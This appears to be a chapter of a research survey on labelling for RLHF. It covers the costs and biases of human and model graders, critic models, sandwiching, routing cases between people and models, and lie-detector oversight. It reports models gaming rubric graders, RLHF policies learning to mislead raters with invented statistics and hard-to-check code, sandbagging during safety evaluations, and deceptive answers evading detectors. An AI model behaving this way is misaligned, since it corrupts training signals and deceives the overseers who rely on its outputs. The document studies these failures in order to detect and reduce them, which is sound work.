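Published prices vary widely, partly because the tasks differ. Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of comparing two summaries at 2023 prices. The human annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took between ten seconds and five minutes per comparison, while those in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) classified TikTok comments as hateful or not. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of about $12 to grade the 12,800 answers in a training run of 50 updates. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives rough current prices.

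| Source | Task | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Compare two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Compare two answers | $0.10 to $0.70 | |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Classify a comment | $0.08 | $0.001 |
| *Autorubric* | Score an answer on about seven criteria | | $0.001 |
| Lambert | Give one piece of preference data | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 |

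In sources that give prices for both human and model labels, the model labels are between 11 and more than 100 times cheaper. The model prices leave out the human work behind the labels, which can determine whether the labels are useful. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. Performance improved steadily after people verified some of the comparisons (fewer than 500,000) and an automatic process curated tens of millions more.

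### Which developers use model graders

AI companies publish little about how they divide labelling between people and models. According to Lambert, Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI to train Claude, has updated the constitution, and has experimented with principles written by outside groups. OpenAI trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer to its written safety policies. For several of its Nemotron models, Nvidia combined human comparisons from Scale AI with feedback from models. Developers and researchers also use rubrics to train models in scientific reasoning, factual accuracy, following instructions and writing research reports.

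Few documented training recipes use a specialized grading model. Lambert explains that the leading general models are already trained extensively to judge outputs, so a specialized grader is mainly useful when the task depends on private information.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained models to decide whether posts and accounts break its rules. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

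At first the reward depended only on whether the policy's verdict matched the expert label. The policy's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many became empty, so Meta added a model grader that scores the reasoning against a rubric based on the rules. People still write the rules and decide the example cases, while the model grader reads the explanations. With reinforcement learning, a few hundred labelled examples often did as well as tens of thousands used for imitation training, but Meta credits this to reinforcement learning in general, not to the rubric specifically.

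Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. In the earlier error formula, $b^2+\sigma^2/n$, human labels have a large $\sigma$ and model labels a large $b$. Lambert recommends starting with model feedback and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. Many companies regard their human data as a major advantage over competitors.

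### Order, length and a taste for their own answers

A grader's choice between two answers can depend on which one it reads first. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to three sizes of PaLM 2 in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times for 18% of the pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest model usually chose the first summary, while the other two usually chose the second.

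Lee and colleagues dealt with this position bias by grading each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of grading runs. If the grader switches its choice when the order changes, the average comes out close to even. Averaging removes the bias, but such a pair then provides hardly any information, and with the smallest model that could happen to more than half of the pairs.

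Grading one answer at a time avoids the problem. Lee and colleagues asked the grader for a mark from 1 to 10 and used its probability for each mark:

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

If a grader assigns a 60% probability to a mark of 7 and 40% to a mark of 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.4. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on such scores to summaries from a policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time. The reward model had learned from the same grader's comparisons.

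Length can also mislead a model grader, as it can a person. The summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 164 after training with model labels, and 161 after training with human labels. People preferred the policy trained on model labels to the policy from before reinforcement learning 71% of the time, but only 59% after a statistical correction for length. The correction makes the evaluation fairer but doesn't stop the policy from writing longer summaries. Lee and colleagues suggest preventing this by adding a term to the training objective to keep lengths similar.

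Studies cited by Lambert also found that models rate their own answers above those of other models. This self-preference matters most when a grader compares different models. If all the answers come from one policy, a general bias towards its style raises every score, and subtracting the average score during training removes most of the effect. Lee and colleagues trained a chatbot on scores from an exact copy of its starting version, and people preferred the result to the original 66% of the time. A developer can reduce self-preference by using graders from several companies, but Gupta and Joshi's survey showed that different models often make the same mistakes.

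### When the policy games the criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training a policy against rubrics for a long time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the grading. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, and most of its mistakes gave too much credit. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

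At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the grader had newly judged the policy to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by update 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

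Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many:

- In 36% of the cases, a criterion required several things and the grader gave credit when only some were present.
- In 35%, the grader gave credit for something that the answer left unstated.
- In 29%, the grader accepted a related claim, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the exact claim.

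Rubric writers could reduce the first kind by making each criterion test only one thing. The other two depend more on how carefully the grader reads.

A better grader can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. After medical training with the stronger grader, a panel of models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

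The rubrics probably encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but they can't list every way it could mislead. Even in HealthBench's physician-written criteria, only 23% of the weight depended on correctness or on leaving something out.

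Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide, without consulting the panel, when to stop training. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 updates of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the grader's scores kept rising. This test can detect that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete. With the stronger grader, the difference kept shrinking even though the panel preferred the original policy's answers when it judged without the rubric.

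The panel's verdicts only approximate expert judgement, although they matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once. They suggest adding criteria for specific mistakes, changing the weights, or updating the rubrics as the policy changes, but did not test any of these.

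## Assistants that find flaws for human raters

A critic points out flaws in another model's output but, unlike a model grader, leaves the label to a person. Critics therefore can't supply millions of labels, but they could improve the smaller number of human labels that developers use to train reward models and check graders.

### What raters miss on their own

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. They used two small open models, now several generations old. One answered two-choice questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. Both tasks have trustworthy answers, because several readers without a time limit had settled each reading question and about 34 tests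 check each program.

The training rewards imitated human judgement, including its weaknesses. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on general comparisons of chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had tried only two or three simple tests on each program.

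Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests. The table gives false positives as a share of the wrong outputs.

| Task and training reward | Rater errors before | Rater errors after | False positives before | False positives after |
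|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. In the first row, raters became less accurate than a coin toss. On programs, their accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.3%. If their mistakes were random, the formula $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is accuracy, implies that the value of a label fell from 0.14 of a perfect one to 0.007. The mistakes probably did more harm than random ones, because training had favoured outputs with flaws that raters overlook.

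The raters tried just as hard with the trained model as with the untrained one. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions with both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments were more consistent. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the rater wrote. One of them passed only 27% of the real tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%.

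When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct outputs instead, it got better at the task, and its wrong outputs misled raters far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused most of the damage. The researchers did not test whether raters with more time would have done better.

### Why pointing out a flaw might help

Critics are useful if a person can check a flaw more easily than find it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. To check this, a person would have to redo the sum. If a critic claims that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, the person only has to add 5 and 9 and check that nothing carries over from the column to the right.

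They also draw an analogy with the theory of computation. People who write demonstrations can only teach a model what they can do themselves, while people who rate outputs can teach it anything they can check. With a critic, they can judge answers by a more demanding standard:

$$y \text{ is good}\iff \text{there is no criticism } c \text{ with } V(y,c)=1$$

Here $V(y,c)$ is 1 if a person who reads criticism $c$ would recognise that it describes a real flaw in answer $y$. The critic searches for such criticisms, and the person only has to judge the ones it finds. This can fail if the critic misses a flaw or if the person misjudges a criticism.

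In a more realistic example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and a critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer who hadn't thought of this can confirm it in seconds, since "/safedir2" begins with "/safedir".

Some flaws are harder to point out. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) notes that a mistake can be spread across many parts of an answer. It adds that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge an extremely complex answer.

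### How to train a critic

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained their critic, a language model, to imitate thousands of human-written criticisms of summaries. Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code.

Reinforcement learning requires people to judge the criticisms, which is difficult with ordinary code. A rater may not notice what a critic has missed or be able to check an obscure claim, and a lot of code has no serious bug to find. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to plant bugs:

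1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT wrote, then describes it as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares four criticisms of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description. They rate whether each one mentions the planted bug, misses other serious problems, or contains invented bugs or trivial complaints. They also rate its overall quality.
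4. The critic trains by RLHF, with a reward model fitted to the overall ratings.
5. Other raters read the critic's comments when they judge new code.

Step 3 becomes much easier because the contractor knows where the bug is. Raters agreed with each other more often about criticisms of code with a planted bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did far worse. Developers can also use planted flaws to test a supervising model.

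The planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the mistakes that models make naturally. CriticGPT also learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

A critic also has to decide how much to report. Longer criticisms catch more real bugs but contain more invented ones. CriticGPT generates 28 candidate criticisms for each piece of code and chooses the one with the highest value of

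$$\text{reward model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticised}.$$

A higher $\lambda$ favours longer criticisms. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would lead to the best labels. Finding out would have required collecting labels and training a policy for each setting, which was too expensive.

### Flaws found with and without help

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Those who also saw eight suggestions from the critic found about 50% more flaws. An earlier trial varied the number of suggestions. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

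| Suggestions shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws listed per summary | Flaws listed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 | 12.6 |

To test whether people listed more flaws simply because they accepted bad suggestions, the researchers had some writers produce misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. People with the critic found the intended flaw 45% of the time, and people without it 27%. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid when people had the critic and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as valid as the rest. Many of the extra criticisms concerned minor flaws, but people with the critic also found more serious ones.

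Larger models were better critics, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticise. But models could sometimes detect that a summary was poor without being able to describe the flaw, so they couldn't help a rater see it. Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that this gap between detecting and describing flaws closed as models grew.

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. On naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. They preferred reviews by people who started from CriticGPT's comments over reviews by unaided people 60% of the time.

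Teams of people and CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. People alone reported the fewest nonexistent bugs, CriticGPT alone reported the most, and the teams fell in between. People in the teams often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so their work reduced false alarms but didn't make the reviews more complete.

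McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of this data wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the person decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no criticism gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from selection, because the 24% includes only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Reading a criticism may also make raters harsher.

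### The cost of false alarms

Every comment takes time to check, so a critic that reports too much can waste the hours it was meant to save. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this in a later code reviewer. They wanted comments with a high value of

$$P\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{check}}-(1-P)\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

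where $P$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $C_{\text{saved}}$ the cost it saves if so, $C_{\text{check}}$ the cost of checking it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ the further damage from a false alarm. Suppose that a correct comment saves ten minutes, checking it takes two, and a false alarm costs another two. The value is then $12P-4$ minutes, so a comment is worth showing only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If the comment is about a typo that would have cost nobody any time, even a correct one has a negative value.

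OpenAI accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Graders used only in training can be more sensitive, since no person has to read each warning. The new reviewer could also search the rest of the program and run code. In tests with GPT-5, this helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, though an author can also change code that was already correct. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs both the reviewer and the author missed.

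### Do the labels get better?

A rater who finds more flaws doesn't necessarily give better labels. For example, a rater comparing two answers may find several new flaws in the worse one, which they would have rejected anyway.

Saunders and colleagues first tried to help people compare answers. They took the combined verdict of five unaided people as the truth, then measured how often one person who was shown criticisms of the answers agreed with it. Criticisms written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. The model's criticisms produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The researchers then switched to counting flaws because the effect was easier to measure.

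OpenAI ran a more direct test with difficult programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions to each problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to choose the right one and couldn't run the code. Jan Leike, who had managed the OpenAI team, considered this "the real test" of whether critics help. Contractors with a critic's help did slightly better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Leike (2024) described the result as "a resounding 'maybe'" in a talk that July, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

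The test may have been unusually hard for the critic. ChatGPT seldom solved these problems, so the researchers generated many attempts to find one that passed, while the critic had only one attempt at finding the bug in the other solution. The critic was also an early version, without the search over candidate criticisms. Leike hoped that a critic trained from a better model would have a clearer effect. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the result is weak evidence of what a current critic could do.

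Neither study trained a policy on labels people gave with a critic's help, although that would be the best test of the efficiency argument. McAleese and colleagues assumed that labels from people who catch more bugs lead to better policies, but warned that this could be wrong because a critic can remove some human biases and introduce others. In the earlier error formula, $b^2+\sigma^2/n$, a critic might reduce $\sigma$ while increasing $b$.

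### People with an unreliable chatbot

The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's answers. The assistant was an ordinary chatbot that had not been trained as a critic. Participants could question it however they liked and restart the conversation when they suspected it was sticking to a false claim.

| | MMLU exam questions | QuALITY with a five-minute limit |
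|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with chatbot, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, estimated | 90.0% | 93.5% |

One person with the chatbot closed 0.55 of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 0.63 on QuALITY. On QuALITY, the time limit was the same with or without the chatbot, so people became more accurate without taking extra time. MMLU had no time limit, and the conversations averaged almost 11 turns, so using the chatbot may have made each answer slower.

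The participants succeeded partly by asking for things they could check. On QuALITY, they asked the chatbot for quotations and looked them up in the story. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice in a new conversation to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

The participants saw the correct answer after every question, an advantage that raters normally lack. So they could find out which strategies worked, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points on average between the first and second halves of the experiment.

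The chatbot also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the four people's combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they didn't know enough about the subject to check them.

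### Trusting an assistant too much or too little

People over-rely on an assistant when they follow it but would have done better without it. They under-rely on it when they reject help that would have led them to the right answer. An average over all cases can hide both problems. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on fact-checking assistants, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind recommended looking separately at cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong.

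The figures below are invented. The last two columns give a rater's overall accuracy with an assistant that is right 80% or 50% of the time.

| Rater | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall, assistant 80% right | Overall, assistant 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 75% | 60% | 72.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-relies | 95% | 20% | 80.0% | 57.5% |
| Under-relies | 77% | 60% | 73.6% | 68.5% |
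| Relies appropriately | 90% | 60% | 84.0% | 75.0% |

With the better assistant, the over-relying rater improves from 72% to 80%, but the assistant would have scored 80% alone, so the developer has paid for human work that added nothing. The rater who relies on it appropriately reaches 84%, because they accept most of the good help and still catch as many of the assistant's mistakes as they would have without its help.

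Over-reliance does more harm if the policy learns to fool the assistant. When the assistant is right only half the time, the over-relying rater does 10 points worse than a rater with no help.

Jain and colleagues explain in their review of earlier research that deferring to an assistant can be a sensible way to save effort. One way to reduce deference is to have people make an initial decision before they see the AI's advice, but this takes time that the advice was supposed to save. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants came up with a similar approach. They asked the chatbot about individual facts before asking it to answer the question, so that a false answer wouldn't influence them.

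The form of the help also matters. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms and found that those that included the AI's verdict and confidence led to over-reliance, while search results and quoted evidence alone did not. Earlier studies found that showing people arguments for and against an answer reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

A critic points out only flaws, so a rater who trusts it too much will reject good answers. A rater may also take the absence of criticism as proof that an answer is good. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk for their code reviewer, because teams could begin to treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee that the code is safe.

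### Asking questions about a whole model

A critic helps a person judge one output at a time. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, plans to train an assistant that answers questions about another model's behaviour in general. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) gives examples of these questions, including whether a model treats users differently after inferring something about their identity, and when it deliberately performs below its ability (sandbagging).

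The assistant would first turn the question into a Python program that runs an experiment. For sandbagging, the program generates 20 tasks of a particular kind and gives each one to the model under study twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation. Another model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. The program then reports whether replies without the label scored more than 1.5 points higher on average. To find where the model sandbags, the assistant has to sample from

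$$P(\text{kind of task}\mid \text{score gap}>1.5).$$

A person can then run the program on the assistant's suggestions and see whether the gap appears. As with a critic, the model searches for flaws and the person checks what it finds.

Transluce would train the assistant in three stages:

1. The assistant learns from a large collection of programs and their results, many of them derived from published research. It predicts some of a program's outputs from the others.
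2. It practises harder searches by reinforcement learning, with rewards that a program can verify.
3. It learns to answer questions in ordinary language.

Running a program reveals the correct output, so people don't have to label the training examples. Steinhardt argues that this data can therefore never be wrong. That is true of the output, but the program may not measure what the person wanted to know. For example, the evaluation label might distract the model, or the model that rates the replies might make mistakes. People would still have to decide whether a gap of 1.5 points is good evidence of sandbagging.

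They would need to examine the design of one experiment and a sample of its results, which could take much less time than judging thousands of outputs separately. The answer could show people which behaviour a reward or rubric needs to address, though it wouldn't label each rollout.

The proposal was still a plan when Steinhardt published it in July 2026, to be carried out in stages that would each test whether the approach was working. Transluce had an encouraging result from a narrower task. It had trained an 8-billion-parameter model to describe what makes individual units in a neural network respond, and the model's descriptions predicted the units' activity better than GPT-4's did.

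## Deciding which cases go to people and which to models

An assistant can improve the labels people give, but people still have to label every case. A developer can also let a model label the cases it handles well and pay people to label only the rest. The simplest rule is to keep the model's label when its confidence is above a threshold and have a person label the case otherwise.

### When a person should take over

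Suppose the rule passes a share $f$ of the cases to people. They get a fraction $h$ of those cases right, and the model would have got a fraction $m$ of them right. Overall accuracy then changes by

$$f\,(h-m).$$

Routing cases to people helps only if they label those cases more accurately than the model would, because the labels on the remaining cases stay the same. People can do so even when the model is more accurate overall, as long as its mistakes are concentrated in cases where people do better.

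Sending a model's low-confidence cases to people helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. If a model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, this rule selects cases more or less at random, and people may replace good labels with worse ones. People also never see the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

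### Checking 1,918 sentences

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence three times, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave a verdict with reasons.

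They ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts, and took the majority verdict of the rest. They used the share of attempts that agreed with this verdict as the model's confidence, which was fairly well calibrated. Raters recruited online, who had not been chosen for skill in fact-checking, judged the same sentences.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy on all sentences |
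|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of about five people | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model, with people's votes where its confidence is 62% or less | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the model's evidence | 91.3% |

The model's confidence was 62% or less for 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. On these, the majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. The formula therefore gives a gain of 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points, which matches the table. If Jain and colleagues had picked 280 sentences at random, people would probably have been less accurate than the model on them, and routing would have lowered overall accuracy by about a point.

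The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflates the measured gain a little. But routing also beat the model alone over a range of thresholds below 74%, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### How many human labels this saves

With routing, people judge 280 sentences and skip the other 1,638, which is 85% of the total. In the first experiment, each sentence had about 5.5 usable ratings, and raters gave 25.2 ratings an hour. At those rates, labelling every sentence takes 419 hours and labelling the 280 takes 61. The time saved may be smaller, because raters gave only about 14 ratings an hour in later experiments on the less certain sentences, although most of those raters also had an assistant's output to read. At 14 an hour, the 280 sentences take 110 hours.

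Routing at this rate sends about one case in seven to people, however large the job. For R1-Zero's 5.32 million rollouts, that would be 777,000 labels, or 31,000 hours of work at 25 labels an hour, even with one rater per rollout. Routing is therefore more practical for the smaller sets of comparisons that train a reward model than for every rollout in a large run.

The gain in accuracy may not be worth those hours either. A label with 91.3% accuracy is worth 0.68 of a perfect one by the earlier formula $(2p-1)^2$, and a label from the model alone is worth 0.57. If the model's mistakes were random, a developer could make up the difference by buying 20% more model labels at almost no cost. Human labelling is more useful where the model's low-confidence mistakes follow a pattern that a policy could learn, or where each label has to be right, as in a test set.

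### Why the model's verdict misled people

Jain and colleagues also showed separate groups of raters different parts of the model's output. The next table gives the accuracy of single raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| Shown to the rater | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
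| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the verdicts with the reasoning did best when the model was right and worst when it was wrong. Routing makes this problem worse because it sends people the sentences on which the model's verdict is least reliable. A rater would have done better to ignore a verdict that is right 60.5% of the time than to adopt it.

Quotations are less risky. They come word for word from web pages, so they can be useful even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The rater also still has to decide what they show. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy on these sentences.

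Raters over-relied on the model even though the screen warned them that its verdict could be wrong. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but this didn't reduce over-reliance. A verdict shown without reasons or a confidence score did no statistically significant harm, so the supporting material may have made the verdict more persuasive.

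### Help that stopped helping

To get the 91.3% in the first table, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. But they opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so some of these raters had more practice than the raters who produced the 89.3%.

A later round suggests that much of the apparent benefit of showing people the evidence may have come from practice. Single raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. Routing with unassisted majority votes reached 90.3%, and showing people the evidence raised this only to 90.5%.

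By this point, showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters can probably find good evidence without help, so the assistant adds less, while its verdicts on these sentences are as unreliable as before. A developer who tests an assistant on beginners should test it again once those raters have some experience, especially since every kind of help made raters slower.

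### Routing comparisons between answers

The fact-checking model could pass on only the cases it was unsure about. Other researchers use a second model to find labels that look wrong even if the first model was confident. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did this for the comparisons used to train chatbots and summarisers:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these choices.
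3. The researchers rank the pairs by how far the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. A small or negative difference suggests that GPT-4o's choice conflicts with the pattern in its other choices.
4. People relabel some of the pairs near the bottom of the ranking. The method reverses the labels at the very bottom automatically.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels and from the AI labels near the top of the ranking. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

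The final reward model relabelled the whole dataset, and a policy was trained on the relabelled data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each policy's answers with those of a model that had not been trained on comparisons.

| Labels used in training | Chatbot answers: win rate | Summaries: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
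| GPT-4o, plus human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected pairs made up only 6% of the chatbot data and 7% of the summary data. Xu and colleagues think the method beat full human labelling because it also removed noisy human labels.

Choosing the right pairs wasn't enough on its own. The full method also counted each human label several times in training and left out the more doubtful AI labels. Without these measures, five rounds of human labelling raised the reward model's accuracy on chatbot answers only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few corrections have little effect if most of the model's mistakes remain in the training data.

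The results in *RLTHF* may be better than a developer could expect with ordinary raters, because the labels that stood for human judgement were probably unusually consistent. The final reward models matched those labels on about 90% of test pairs, while the raters in Stiennon and colleagues' summarising study agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied comparisons on which people have different preferences. A small model predicts which answer a particular person would choose, and three larger models make their own predictions. If the small model gives the first answer a probability $p$ and the larger ones give it $\mu$ on average, the small model's expected squared error is

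$$s=\mu(1-p)^2+(1-\mu)p^2.$$

Suppose the small model is 90% sure of the first answer but the larger models give it only 30%. Then $s$ is 0.57. If all the models give it 50%, $s$ is 0.25. The rule therefore gives priority to confident predictions to which the larger models give a low probability. Routing by the small model's confidence would miss these cases. The rule still misses mistakes that all four models share.

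The method can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly, because a model can do well on average and still serve some people poorly. With this kind of weighting and true labels for 20% of the comparisons, policies closed 75% to 86% of the gap between policies trained only on AI labels and those trained only on true labels. The people in these tests were invented profiles with synthetic preferences.

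A developer can also route cases between two models. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) pass the cases that a cheap reward model is unsure about to a stronger, more expensive model.

### Sending suspected lies to trusted reviewers

Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make a policy better at misleading raters. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested a way to focus expert time on the answers most likely to be deceptive.

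The lie detector is a simple classifier trained on examples labelled truthful or deceptive. Its input is the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an answer. If its score for an answer exceeds a threshold, a trusted reviewer judges the answer, and otherwise a cheap rater does. The resulting preferences are used in ordinary RLHF.

The researchers simulated both kinds of reviewer. The simulated reviewers preferred a lie to the honest answer 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie and 12% of the time when the detector caught it. With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the labelled data, undetected lies fell from 34% of the trained policy's answers for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion.

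Routing may not fully explain this trend. Larger models already lied less before reinforcement learning, while larger reward models learned the cheap rater's preference for lies at least as well as smaller ones did. The trend was reliable only when the detector caught at least 80% of the lies. In an earlier study that Cundy (2025) described in the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, poor detectors produced policies that gave deceptive answers more than 80% of the time.

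The method became impractical when the detector was trained on different data. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of conversation flagged 1.9% of a Qwen model's honest answers, while one trained on another dataset flagged at least 43%. The policies remained about as honest, but if 50 of 1,000 answers were lies, reviewers would have to read about 450 answers instead of about 63.

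The detector had similar trouble when it had learned from text by other models but the training data came from the model being trained. When set to catch most lies, it flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's honest answers. A developer who wants to save expert time therefore first needs reliably labelled examples of lies and honest answers that resemble the outputs in training.

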